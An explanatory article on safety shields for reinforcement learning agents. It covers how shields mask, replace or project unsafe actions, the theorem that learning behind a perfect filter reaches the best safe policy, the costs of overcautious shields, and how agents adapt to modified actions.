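# How safety shields change what reinforcement learning agents learn

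## What a shield is and where it acts during learning

A safety shield checks each action a reinforcement learning agent proposes and blocks or replaces unsafe ones before they take effect. Engineers want shields mainly for machines that can do damage, such as cars, drones and robot arms, because an agent that learns by trial and error will make mistakes as it learns. Some shields are used only after training, while others also run during it. A shield that runs during training affects the policy the agent learns, because the agent learns from the consequences of its actions and the shield changes those consequences.

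### Reinforcement learning in brief

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent interacts with an environment in discrete steps. At each step it observes a state (for a car, position and speed) and chooses an action (how hard to brake). The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that measures how well the step went. The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

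A policy π(a | s) assigns a probability to each action in each state. The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now. The agent's goal is a policy with the highest expected return.

Most learning methods estimate how good states and actions are. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under the current policy. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. The advantage is the difference Q(s, a) − V(s). *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) describes it as whether an action is better or worse than the policy's average action in that state.

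Q-learning methods estimate Q and pick the action with the highest estimate. Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy is usually a neural network with weights θ. The algorithm estimates the gradient of the expected return with respect to θ, which is the direction in which a small change in the weights raises that return fastest. In practice, moving the weights in this direction makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative one less likely. Actor-critic methods also train a second network, the critic, to estimate the values. The critic helps train the policy (the actor), but according to *ReLU to the Rescue* (2023), it does not generally make the decisions.

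The agent cannot learn what an action does without trying it, or at least trying something similar. This trial and error, called exploration, is the main reason reinforcement learning is unsafe by default. The agent can learn from a penalty for bad outcomes only after some have occurred.

Algorithms also differ in which data they can use. On-policy algorithms, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), update the policy only with recent experience from the current policy. Off-policy algorithms can learn from actions that another policy chose, so they store old experience in a replay buffer and reuse it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) puts DQN, TD3 and SAC in this group, and describes on-policy training as usually more stable and off-policy training as usually needing less data. This matters for shields because a shield can make the action in the data differ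 from the one the policy chose.

### Why a shield has to look ahead

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought the word "shield" into reinforcement learning from earlier work on software that enforces rules on a running system. Control engineers, who mostly work with continuous systems such as robots and aircraft, call the same thing a safety filter or run time assurance. A shield can also protect a system that isn't a learning agent, such as a plane flown by a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a steep turn over Arizona in May 2016. As the jet dived, an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

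Whatever the field, the proposed action is the one the agent's policy (or the pilot) chose, and the executed action is the one that reaches the environment. An override occurs when the shield makes them differ.

A shield should override any action that would make breaking a rule unavoidable. If it rejects only actions whose next state breaks a rule, it intervenes too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car still satisfies the constraint because it has not hit anything, but no driver can prevent the crash.

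A less extreme case shows when a shield has to intervene. Suppose a car can brake at up to 8 m/s². From speed v it needs v²/16 metres to stop, which is 25 metres at 20 m/s. The car is travelling at that speed, 30 metres from a wall, and the agent proposes to coast for the next half second. That would leave the car 20 metres from the wall, still moving at 20 m/s. A shield that checked only whether the next state was a collision would allow this. But the car would still need 25 metres to stop, so even with full braking it would hit the wall at about 9 m/s. If it braked fully during that half second instead, it would be 21 metres away at 16 m/s and could stop in 16 metres. Coasting is therefore the unsafe action, even though the crash comes more than a second later.

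*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) states the general idea in terms of sets of states. A set is controlled-invariant if some policy can keep the system inside it forever. This means every state in the set has an action that keeps the system in the set at the next step. A controlled-invariant set with no failure states is a safe set. The largest one, the maximal safe set, contains every state from which some policy can stay safe forever. For the car, these are the states where the distance to the wall is at least v²/16.

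The safe action set in a given state contains the actions that keep the next state inside the maximal safe set under every disturbance the model allows. The shield only has to check one step ahead at run time, because the maximal safe set includes only states from which the system can be kept safe from then on.

Finding some safe set is easy. Hsu and colleagues point out that a robot standing still in a clear spot can stay safe by never moving. Such a robot is not very useful, so engineers want a permissive shield, one that allows much of what is truly safe. The most permissive shield overrides only actions that would leave the maximal safe set. Hsu and colleagues prove that this shield exists, but add that nobody can tractably compute it for most robots of practical interest. Working shields therefore block some safe actions to avoid allowing unsafe ones. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*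 (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the safe actions from the smaller set that a given verification method can prove safe. Its formal guarantee requires that the verifier never accept an unsafe action, but allows it to reject safe ones.

### Masking, replacement, fallback and projection

Shields differ in what they do about an unsafe action, and the differences matter a good deal more for learning than for safety.

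Masking removes the unsafe actions before the agent chooses. Alshiekh and colleagues call this preemptive shielding. At each step the shield supplies a list of safe actions, and the agent picks one. With a finite set of actions, this means setting the probability of every unsafe action to zero and rescaling the rest. If a policy accelerates with probability 0.5, coasts with 0.3 and brakes with 0.2, and only accelerating is unsafe, then the masked policy coasts with probability 0.6 and brakes with 0.4. The action the agent picks is always the one carried out. However, the shield must work out the whole safe action set at every step, and the learning algorithm must accept that set as an input. This is awkward for continuous actions. Krasowski and colleagues built a version that scales the agent's full range of actions down to the safe range, but it requires both ranges to be boxes with the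 same centre.

With replacement, the agent chooses an action first, and the shield leaves it unchanged if it is safe or substitutes a safe one if it is not. Alshiekh and colleagues call this post-posed shielding. In their basic construction, the substitute is arbitrary but fixed for each situation. In a variant they also propose, the agent ranks several actions and the shield executes the first safe one, choosing an action outside the ranking only if every ranked action is unsafe. Krasowski and colleagues describe drawing the substitute at random from the safe actions. A replacing shield can be added to a policy that has already finished training, and the agent does not need any information about the shield.

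Masking and replacement are nearly interchangeable as rules about what to allow. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows how to convert between them. The choices that a replacing shield leaves alone form a mask, and adding a rule for which action to execute instead of a disallowed one turns a mask into a replacing shield. The difference matters for a learning algorithm because, under replacement, the agent can propose one action and receive the result of another.

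Some shields do not search for a good substitute. They switch to a fallback action from a backup policy that engineers designed beforehand, such as full braking. Model predictive shielding is the standard example, and it works in a loop:

1. The shield simulates the proposed action for one step, then the backup policy for a fixed number of further steps.
2. If the simulated run breaks no constraint and ends in a small set known to be safe, for instance standing still, the shield executes the proposal.
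3. Otherwise it executes the backup policy's action.

Step 3 is safe because the shield accepted the previous proposal only after confirming that the backup policy could take over from the resulting state. In the car example above, the proposal to coast fails this check because the car would hit the wall even if it braked afterwards, so the shield brakes at the full 8 m/s².

Model predictive shielding checks the backup manoeuvre rather than the agent's own plan. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a common source of overcaution. If the only backup is to brake in a straight line, the shield can override a car that is about to steer around an obstacle, even though steering would have avoided it. A related method, gatekeeper, tests a range of later moments for switching to the backup. Kim and colleagues prove that it leaves the agent alone in every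 state where model predictive shielding does.

Projection executes the safe action closest to the proposal. Writing a for the proposal, the shield solves

minimise ‖a′ − a‖ over all a′ in the safe action set

and executes the solution. A safe proposal is its own closest safe action, so it passes unchanged. For the coasting car the answer is to brake at about 3.8 m/s², the mildest braking after which the car can still stop in time. The fallback shield brakes more than twice as hard in the same situation. Projection needs a meaningful distance between actions, which steering angles and motor torques have and which "open the door" and "call the lift" do not.

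### How engineers compute a shield, and what the guarantee assumes

Every method needs a model of how actions affect the environment, at least in the ways that matter for safety. The model does not include the reward, so a shield for a delivery drone can work without information about the parcel's destination.

For systems with finitely many states, Alshiekh and colleagues use a safety game. They build it from a rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the tank never overflows", and an abstraction, a coarse model that covers everything the real environment might do. In this game, the environment tries to force a violation of the rule and the agent tries to avoid one. The states from which the agent can always avoid a violation form the winning region, and the shield allows exactly the actions that stay in this region whatever the environment does next.

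*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains how an algorithm finds the winning region by working backwards. The algorithm starts with the set of states that already violate the rule, then adds every state from which the environment can force the next step into the set, whatever the agent does. It repeats this until there are no more states to add, and the states left outside the set form the winning region.

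Alshiekh and colleagues use a 100-litre hot water tank as their running example. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. Each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. The resulting game has 602 states, and its solution forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. This limit follows from the worst case, in which three seconds of inflow add 6 litres and nothing flows out, rather than from an explicit rule.

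The proof holds only while the real tank behaves as the abstraction allows. If the tank does something the abstraction rules out, the construction counts the game as won and sets no requirements for what happens afterwards.

When there is always a small chance of disaster, worst-case reasoning can forbid almost every action, so probabilistic shields accept some risk. Könighofer and colleagues call an action safe if the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps stays below a threshold, assuming the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. These probabilities come from model checking, a family of algorithms for verifying properties of formal models. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) computes them during operation and sets the threshold relative to the safest available action.

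This guarantee does not keep the risk of a whole run below the limit, because the shield applies the limit anew at each step. Könighofer and colleagues' 2025 article describes a four-step process in which a risky action fails with probability 0.1 each time and the whole run should fail with probability at most 0.1. The shield allows the risky action at every step because the agent could act safely from then on. An agent that takes it all four times fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent.

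A better rule cannot fully fix this. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can both keep the overall risk under a given limit for every policy and leave unchanged every policy that already respects the limit. Their example has two branches with a risky action in each. A policy exceeds the limit only if it takes the risky action in both branches, but a shield has information only about the branch the agent entered.

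For continuous systems, reachability analysis approximates the maximal safe set on a grid of states. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six variables.

Control barrier functions take less computation to run. A barrier function b assigns each state a safety margin that is zero or more on the safe set. The shield projects the proposed action onto the set of actions that do not let the margin shrink too fast, b(next state) − b(state) ≥ −α(b(state)), for a chosen increasing function α. For the braking car, b can be the distance to the wall minus v²/16, which is 5 metres at the start. If α lets the margin fall by at most a fifth per step, the margin must be at least 4 metres after the first step, so the shield brakes at about 7.1 m/s² instead of the 3.8 that safety strictly requires. Finding a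 valid b for a complicated machine is difficult. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) note in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* that such a function generally captures only part of the maximal safe set.

Predictive safety filters compute safe actions at run time rather than in advance. At each step, the filter plans a short trajectory that starts with an action as close as possible to the one the agent proposed, obeys all constraints, and ends in a small safe set. Schoellig and colleagues state that some controller must be able to keep the system in that set for the filter to protect it indefinitely. The filter must also solve an optimisation problem within every control cycle, which is hard when the dynamics are nonlinear.

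All of these guarantees hold only for the model. Robust versions tolerate any disturbance within stated bounds but guarantee nothing beyond them. Hobbs and colleagues state that when a real system deviates significantly from its model, the guarantees derived from the model are invalid. A shield can keep the system out of every state marked "collision", but, as Könighofer and colleagues note, it cannot ensure that a vision system has classified an object correctly.

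### Shields and penalties for unsafe outcomes

An older and simpler way to discourage accidents is to subtract from the reward when one happens. A more refined version counts safety costs separately and has the agent maximise its reward subject to a limit on the expected total cost. Schoellig and colleagues describe this second version as trading strict guarantees for average ones. Neither approach blocks any particular action, so the agent can still crash, and it learns from crashes to avoid them.

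This approach has the advantage of not needing a model of the environment. Krasowski and colleagues recommend such methods where unsafe actions do no major damage. Where unsafe actions do cause major damage, these methods are risky because the agent is most dangerous early in training and isn't guaranteed to be safe even at the end.

Alshiekh and colleagues compared shielded and unshielded agents in a small simulated driving task, in which a car had to circle a block and received a penalty for hitting a wall. The unshielded agent improved steadily but was still crashing when the simulation ended. The shielded agent never crashed and learned faster. In one of their grid worlds, a shielded agent reached the top reward, but an unshielded agent with large penalties did not. These are toy problems, and the grid world shield had an exact model to work from, so the results are more useful as an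 illustration of the difference than as a measure of its size.

Shields and penalties can also be combined. With an intervention penalty, for example, the agent loses reward each time the shield overrides it. Unlike an ordinary safety penalty, which depends on the outcome, this penalty depends on the action the agent proposed.

### A speed example

A problem with a single decision shows how a shield affects the agent's reward. The agent proposes a speed u between 0 and 2, and an executed speed above 1 causes a crash. The task reward, −(speed − 1.5)², depends on the executed speed and is highest at 1.5, which is above the crash threshold.

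Without a shield or a penalty, the best speed is 1.5, which earns 0 and crashes. With a penalty of c for crashing, speed 1.5 earns −c, while the best speed that avoids the crash, which is 1, earns −(1 − 1.5)² = −0.25. The agent therefore does better to stay safe only if c exceeds 0.25. Even with c = 100, it has to crash a few times to learn that speed 1.5 is worse.

Now add a shield that projects. The safe speeds run from 0 to 1, and the closest safe speed to any proposal is min(u, 1). A proposal of 0.4 passes unchanged, and a proposal of 1.7 becomes 1. The agent therefore receives

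- −(u − 1.5)² if it proposes u below 1,
- −(1 − 1.5)² = −0.25 if it proposes u of 1 or more.

Among safe speeds, the reward rises from −2.25 at a standstill to −0.25 at speed 1, the best safe speed, because the reward increases as the speed approaches 1.5. Other kinds of shield would handle the unsafe proposal of 1.7 differently. A fallback shield that stops the vehicle would replace it with 0, for a reward of −2.25, and a shield that picks a random safe speed would give an average reward of about −1.08.

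To the agent, the original environment and the shield behave like one new environment, the filtered environment, in which every proposal has a safe effect. Alshiekh and colleagues use this view to argue that learning algorithms that converge on ordinary MDPs also converge behind a shield, as long as the shield's replacement rule stays fixed. However, the filtered environment can reward safe and unsafe proposals equally. In the speed example, every proposal from 1 to 2 earns exactly −0.25, so an agent that has learned to drive at the limit receives the same reward as one that proposes to go twice as fast.

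## Whether the best safe policy can still be learned

In the speed example, the best speed that avoids a crash earns −0.25, and an agent behind the projecting shield can earn exactly that. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that an agent behind the right shield can learn to do as well as the best policy that is always safe. Many researchers had doubted this because they expected a shield to disrupt learning and leave the agent with a worse policy than it could have reached by other safe means.

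This section compares the learned policy with the best safe policy, which may earn less than the best policy overall, just as speed 1 earns less than speed 1.5.

### The theorem and its proof

Oh and colleagues define a safety-critical MDP as an ordinary MDP with a failure set, which contains the states that must never occur, such as contact with a wall. A policy is safe only if its probability of ever entering the failure set is zero, which is a stricter requirement than a limit on expected cost. The goal is to find the safe policy with the highest expected return.

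Oh and colleagues show that a policy is safe from every state in the maximal safe set exactly when it picks only actions from the safe action set. In this setting, the safe action set must account for every next state with positive probability.

Their perfect filter is the most permissive shield, written as a function φ that takes a state s and a proposal a and returns the executed action. It satisfies two conditions in every state of the maximal safe set:

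- φ(s, a) is in the safe action set for every proposal a.
- φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already in the safe action set.

The definition allows any rule for replacing an unsafe action with a safe one, such as projection or a fallback action, as long as the rule never changes.

The filtered environment has the maximal safe set as its states, the reward r(s, φ(s, a)) and the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)). The theorem then has three parts:

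1. **Safe learning.** Whatever the algorithm and however bad its current policy, the system never leaves the maximal safe set during training.
2. **Convergence.** An algorithm that converges on ordinary discounted MDPs with bounded rewards also converges in the filtered environment.
3. **Optimality.** Suppose a policy's expected return in the filtered environment is within ε of the best possible there. Run through the same filter in the original environment, it is safe and within ε of the best safe policy.

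Each episode starts in the maximal safe set, and each executed action keeps the system there, so by induction the system stays safe throughout learning. The case for convergence relies on an earlier argument by Alshiekh and colleagues that the filtered environment is itself an MDP.

The proof of optimality compares two equations. In any MDP, the best achievable value of a state is the highest sum, over the available actions, of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. For an agent restricted to safe actions in the original environment, this gives

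V(s) = max over a in the safe action set of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }.

For an agent in the filtered environment, which may propose anything, it gives

V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] },

where s′ is the state that follows φ(s, a). As a runs through all possible proposals, φ(s, a) runs through exactly the safe action set. The filter never returns anything outside that set, and it can return any action in it, because the agent only has to propose that action. Both equations therefore maximise over the same actions. With a discount factor below 1, such an equation has only one bounded solution, so the best values are equal.

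A policy earns the same return in both environments because the rewards and next states depend only on the executed actions.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, extend the result to games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If each player has a perfect filter, applying the filters to the policies in an equilibrium of the filtered game gives an equilibrium among safe policies. By similar reasoning, a player who could gain by switching to another safe policy could make the same gain in the filtered game, because the filter would leave that policy's actions unchanged. The result covers only opponents who also stay safe.

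### Many optimal proposals, one behaviour

The theorem determines how well the agent's executed actions perform, but not which actions the agent proposes. In the speed example, a policy is optimal under the projecting shield whether it always proposes 2, always proposes 1, or proposes a random number between 1 and 2. In all three cases, the agent drives at speed 1 and earns −0.25.

The number of optimal proposals depends on the replacement rule. If the shield stops the vehicle instead of projecting, a proposal of 2 earns −2.25 and only a proposal of exactly 1 is optimal. Both shields are perfect filters, and the best return with either is −0.25, so the theorem applies to both in the same way.

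Learning is very different under the two shields, though. Under projection, the reward is flat above 1, so a gradient method has no direction to follow there. Under the stopping shield, a proposal of 1 earns −0.25 and a proposal of 1.01 earns −2.25. An agent that explores by adding random noise to its proposals therefore does better by aiming somewhat below 1, and it reaches the optimum only as the noise shrinks to zero.

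### When the shield blocks too much

Most working shields block some actions that a perfect filter would allow. The proof still applies to a fixed shield of this kind if it never alters an action it allows and always allows at least one action. The smaller set of allowed actions then replaces the safe action set in the first equation. The agent can learn the best policy that the shield allows, which may be much worse than the best safe one.

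Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 on arrival, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. It can arrive on the third step through a narrow corridor, for a return of 10 × 0.9² = 8.1, or on the eighth step by a detour, for 10 × 0.9⁷ ≈ 4.8. The corridor leaves 20 cm on each side, and the robot strays at most 5 cm from its line, so the corridor is safe. But if the shield requires 30 cm of clearance, it blocks the turn into the corridor, and the best return the robot can learn is 4.8, a loss of about 41 percent. More training does not help, because the robot never enters the corridor. Its learning curve would still level off, as it would at the true optimum.

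The same shield could block a hundred safe actions elsewhere without reducing performance, if the best route uses none of them. The share of safe actions a shield blocks is therefore a poor measure of its effect on performance.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a small example of how a shield can be overcautious even when the model has no errors. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the pair (1, 1) is unsafe. The team earns most from (1, 0). A shield that judges each agent separately has to forbid both from choosing 1, since the other might also choose 1, and this leaves only (0, 0). Adalat and colleagues recover (1, 0) through commitments. If the second agent's shield holds it to 0, the first agent's shield can safely allow 1.

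*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measures how much overcaution lowers returns in a task whose optimum can be calculated. The agent moves a point along a line by setting its acceleration to a value between −1 and 1. Positions more than 1 from the centre are unsafe, but the reward is highest at a distance of 2, so the best safe policy brakes as late as it can. Zhang and colleagues trained PPO behind an exact filter and behind a simplified filter that ignores the limit on acceleration. A setting in the simplified filter controls how early it slows the point down. They also trained their own filter from data, without a model. Returns closer to zero are better.

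| How the agent trained | Return | Runs that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated optimum (no learning) | −219.37 | 100% |
| Behind the exact filter | −219.40 | 100% |
| Behind the learned filter | −220.64 | 100% |
| Behind the simplified filter, slowing early | −241.39 | 99.95% |
| Behind the simplified filter, slowing late | −187.46 | 0% |

With the exact filter, the agent came within 0.03 of the optimum, as the theorem predicts. The early-slowing filter made the return about 10 percent worse. The system is very simple, but this let Zhang and colleagues compare the agents with a known optimum.

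A lack of data can also make a shield overcautious. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) build shields for environments whose transition probabilities are unknown. They sample each action in each state, compute a range that probably contains each true probability, and design the shield for the worst case within those ranges. They tested this on two variants of each of three simulated environments, with between 10 and 20,000 samples per state and action. With few samples, the shields met the safety requirement but the agents collected less reward than they could have. In one variant of the game Pacman, the smallest sample sizes were too small to build a shield. With more samples, rewards came close to those of agents whose shields were built from the exact probabilities.

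Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also bound the loss. Suppose the shield's estimates of the lowest achievable risk are at most e too high, and the estimate for the starting state is below the allowed risk by a margin m. If every total return lies between −B and B, then an agent whose shield works with the full state loses at most 2B × e/(e + m). With m = 0.05, the agent loses at most a third of B if e is 0.01, and at most about 4 percent of B if e is 0.001. Uncertainty about the transition probabilities adds terms to the bound, which shrink as samples accumulate.

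### When some risk is acceptable

Oh and colleagues' theorem applies only when the allowed risk is zero. In that case, a single shield can make every policy safe and leave every safe policy unchanged. When some risk is allowed, the impossibility result of Heck and colleagues applies, and such a shield does not exist in general.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues solve this problem by having the agent give the shield the missing information. At each step, the agent also declares how to divide the remaining risk budget among the possible next states, and the shield checks that the division stays within the budget. In Heck and colleagues' example with two branches, to take the risky action in one branch, the agent has to assign the budget to that branch before it learns which one it will enter.

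*ProSh* (2025) has a similar result for risk estimates that an agent learns without a model. If the estimates are off by at most Δ, shielded policies that start with a budget of d + 2Δ can match the best policy with expected cost at most d. The safety guarantee is weaker, however, because their actual expected cost can reach d + 2Δ + Δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor for costs. With Δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, that is 0.12 above the limit d.

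### The other premises

The convergence argument requires the shield to stay fixed during training. If the shield changes, the same proposed action in the same state can have different effects at different times, so the filtered environment is no longer a single MDP. But an overcautious shield has to change to improve. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that adapts continuously to new data. It identifies a trade-off between safety and exploration, because the agent may have to try actions that the current shield forbids to collect the data that would improve it.

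Heck and colleagues describe a shield that remains safe if it adds actions to its allowed set between episodes, but can become unsafe if it adds them at every step. In their two-branch example, a shield that updates at every step could allow the risky action in whichever branch the agent entered, and therefore in both.

However, changes to the shield do not always hurt performance. Zhang and colleagues' learned filter changed throughout training, but when they froze the finished filter and trained a new agent with it, the return was nearly the same (−221.09, compared with −220.64 with the changing filter).

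**The shield must be correct.** The late-slowing filter in the table lets the point reach speeds from which it cannot brake in time. The agent using this filter scored better than the best safe policy, but broke the limit in every run. A reward-maximising agent is likely to exploit such a gap when doing so earns more reward. For the same reason, Zhang and colleagues state that the theorem does not guarantee the safety of their learned filter, even though it performed well.

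**Episodes start in safe states.** If a car is already too close to the wall to stop, projection has no safe action to choose. Oh and colleagues prove that from any state outside the maximal safe set, no policy that chooses its actions from the current state can avoid failure with certainty. Engineers can usually choose the starting states in a simulator, but a real robot may be pushed or switched on in a bad position. In such cases, Zhang and colleagues' filter chooses the action with the least predicted harm. In their line task, failure was already unavoidable from 350 of the sampled starting states, and the filter braked immediately from these.

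**The learner converges.** The theorem extends existing convergence guarantees to the filtered environment but does not create new ones. Oh and colleagues give Q-learning with a table of values as one example. Its convergence proof requires suitable step sizes and enough exploration, and both conditions must also hold behind the shield. Agents with large neural networks often have no such guarantee. An algorithm can also settle on a poor policy, and the optimality result does not cover that case. The theorem also gives no estimate of how long a learner will take to reach the optimum.

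**The same shield runs after training.** Without its shield, the policy that always proposes 2 drives at 2 and crashes. Replacing the shield with another perfect filter can also reduce performance. If that policy trained behind the projecting shield and then runs behind the stopping shield, it stays safe, but the vehicle never moves and earns −2.25 instead of −0.25. Wu and colleagues therefore use the same filter for training and deployment.

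### Experiments in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested their approach on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated robot tasks. Both involve a small car with two driven wheels inside a square wall. In the Goal task, the car earns reward by approaching a fixed target and must avoid the wall and four pillars. In the Circle task, it earns reward by driving fast along a circle and must not cross the wall.

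They compared two filters, neither of which is perfect. Both use a fallback policy that Oh and colleagues trained beforehand with reinforcement learning:

- The rollout-based filter works like model predictive shielding. The car must be able to come almost to a standstill safely within 100 simulated steps of the fallback policy.
- The value-based filter skips the simulation and relies on a neural network's estimate of whether the car can stay safe. This estimate can be wrong.

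The task policies used with both filters were trained with SAC. The comparison methods were SAC without a filter, where a crash ended the episode and the agent therefore lost its future reward, and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which maximises return subject to a limit on expected cost. Each method ran with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

The rollout-based filter had no violations in either task with any seed. The value-based filter had some, but fewer than either unfiltered method. CPO had the most violations on Goal, and plain SAC had the most on Circle.

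On Goal, the agents trained with the two filters earned nearly identical returns and at least matched plain SAC. CPO earned much less within the step limit but caught up with longer training. On Circle, the agent trained with the rollout-based filter earned clearly more than all the others, and CPO remained below it even after extra training. Oh and colleagues suggest that the Circle reward encourages speed, so an unfiltered car hits the wall repeatedly, while the filter keeps the episode going and the data useful. On Goal, the direct path to the target often avoids the obstacles anyway, so the filter has less to prevent.

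These results are good evidence that a shield need not hurt performance, but weaker evidence that the agents reached the best safe policy, because nobody has calculated the optimum for these tasks. The violation counts also cover only the training of the task policy. Training the fallback policy took another two million simulated steps, at least 13 times as many as either task, though engineers can reuse a filter for other tasks with the same robot and hazards without repeating that training. Oh and colleagues chose the value-based filter's safety threshold by trying several and keeping the one with the best combination of return and violations, so the results somewhat overstate how well that filter performs.

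### What remains of the earlier view

Oh and colleagues cite several earlier papers for the view that shields limit performance. In one of them, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) make an argument that still holds. If an agent learns which action is best while ignoring the projection, and a shield then projects that action onto the safe set by choosing the closest safe action, the result is not always the best safe action.

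Suppose a robot is heading for an obstacle and can avoid it by turning at least 10 degrees left, for a reward of 5, or at least 12 degrees right, for a reward of 8. An agent that learned without the obstacle proposes to go straight. The shield projects this to the closest safe action, 10 degrees left, so the robot earns 5. An agent that trains behind the shield finds that proposing to go straight earns 5 and proposing 12 degrees right earns 8, so it can learn to propose the right turn. For Q-learning, Gros and colleagues recommend skipping the projection and choosing the safe action with the highest estimated value, which also leads to the right turn.

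Their result is therefore compatible with the later theorem, because the loss they describe comes from learning that disregards the shield, while the theorem assumes that the agent learns in the filtered environment. The theorem does contradict the broader belief that enforcing safety on actions must lower the best performance an agent can reach. There are still two practical reasons for pessimism. Real shields are usually overcautious, and even with a perfect shield, an agent may take too long to find the best policy.

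Zhang and colleagues measured the loss from leaving the filter out of the policy's training. The return fell from −220.64 to −230.45 in the line task and from 19.20 to 8.96 in a version of the Circle task, where the share of safe runs also fell from 100 to 98.4 percent. They attribute the lower returns to the policy not adapting to the filter. The drop in safety probably occurred instead because their filter learns from the same stored experience, and a policy that never adapts adds more unsafe proposals to it, which may make a good filter harder to learn.

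## Whether the agent adapts to the shield or ignores it

Oh and colleagues' optimality theorem applies to an agent that learns in the filtered environment, where the agent's actions are its proposals. When the shield overrides a proposal, however, a learning algorithm could store the reward with either the proposed action or the executed one. This choice can determine whether the agent learns to take the shield into account or acts as if there were no shield.

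In the speed example with the projecting shield, an algorithm that records proposals learns that all proposals of 1 or more earn the same reward, and the vehicle drives at 1. An algorithm that records executed speeds stores a proposal of 1.7 as a speed of 1, so all its data lie between 0 and 1. Suppose it fits a quadratic curve to speeds 0, 0.5 and 1, which earn −2.25, −1 and −0.25. The curve is −2.25 + 3a − a², where a is the speed, and it peaks at 1.5 with a predicted reward of 0. The agent therefore proposes 1.5, but the shield executes 1 and the algorithm records a reward of −0.25 for that speed. The curve already predicts that reward correctly, so the agent keeps proposing 1.5 however long it trains.

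This does no harm under the projecting shield, because the vehicle drives at 1 either way. Under the shield that stops the vehicle, each proposal of 1.5 earns −2.25. The algorithm stores this as the reward for speed 0. That again fits the curve exactly, so the agent never improves. An algorithm that records the proposed speed would choose 1 instead.

### A model of modified actions

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies this problem in general. Its modified-action MDP adds to an ordinary MDP the function P_A(a | π, s), which gives the probability that the environment receives action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. Without a shield, this is π(a | s). Under masking, it is π(a | s) rescaled over the allowed actions. Under projection in the speed example, the probability of executing speed 1 is the total probability that the policy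 gives to speeds of 1 or more.

Besides shields, P_A can represent a worn motor that carries out commands unreliably, or a supervisor who inspects the whole policy before letting the agent act. Langlois and Everitt call π the virtual policy and the resulting distribution of executed actions the empirical policy.

In an ordinary MDP, several definitions of the best policy are equivalent. Langlois and Everitt show that they can give different answers when something modifies the agent's actions.

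Under reward maximisation, the best policy is the one with the highest expected return in the environment with overrides. Evolution strategies pursue this objective by trying many variants of a policy and favouring those that score well. They use only each variant's total return, which already reflects the effects of overrides.

Q-learning relies on a different condition, Bellman optimality:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)].

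Here a is the executed action, and the maximum runs over all actions, including those the shield would override. P_A does not appear in the equation, so the solution is the best policy for the original environment without a shield.

The third objective, policy value, replaces the maximum with the value of the action that the policy takes next, and requires the policy to pick the action with the highest Q. With overrides, "the action that the policy takes next" has two meanings:

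- The virtual version draws a′ from the agent's own policy. Its solution is again the best policy without a shield.
- The empirical version draws a′ from P_A, so Q includes the effect of later overrides. However, the agent still picks its current action as if the shield were certain to execute it.

An agent with the empirical objective therefore adapts to future overrides but ignores the one its current action may trigger. A small experiment by Langlois and Everitt demonstrates this with a faulty control. The agent chooses only once, among options worth 1, 0 and −1, so it has no later overrides to adapt to. The control favours whichever options the policy makes less likely. Q-learning and the algorithms for both versions of policy value learned to propose the best option, and earned −0.46 on average. An evolution strategy learned to propose mostly the worst option and earned 0.55.

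### The update rules

Suppose the environment receives action a in state s, returns reward r and moves to state s′. Each of the three value-based algorithms then moves its estimate towards a target:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[target − Q(s, a)],

where α is a step size between 0 and 1. Only the targets differ.

| Algorithm | Target | Next action a′ |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | r + γ max Q(s′, a′) | The action with the highest estimate |
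| Virtual Sarsa | r + γ Q(s′, a′) | A draw from the agent's policy |
| Empirical Sarsa | r + γ Q(s′, a′) | The action executed in s′ |

Sarsa takes its name from the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. Without overrides, its two versions are equivalent.

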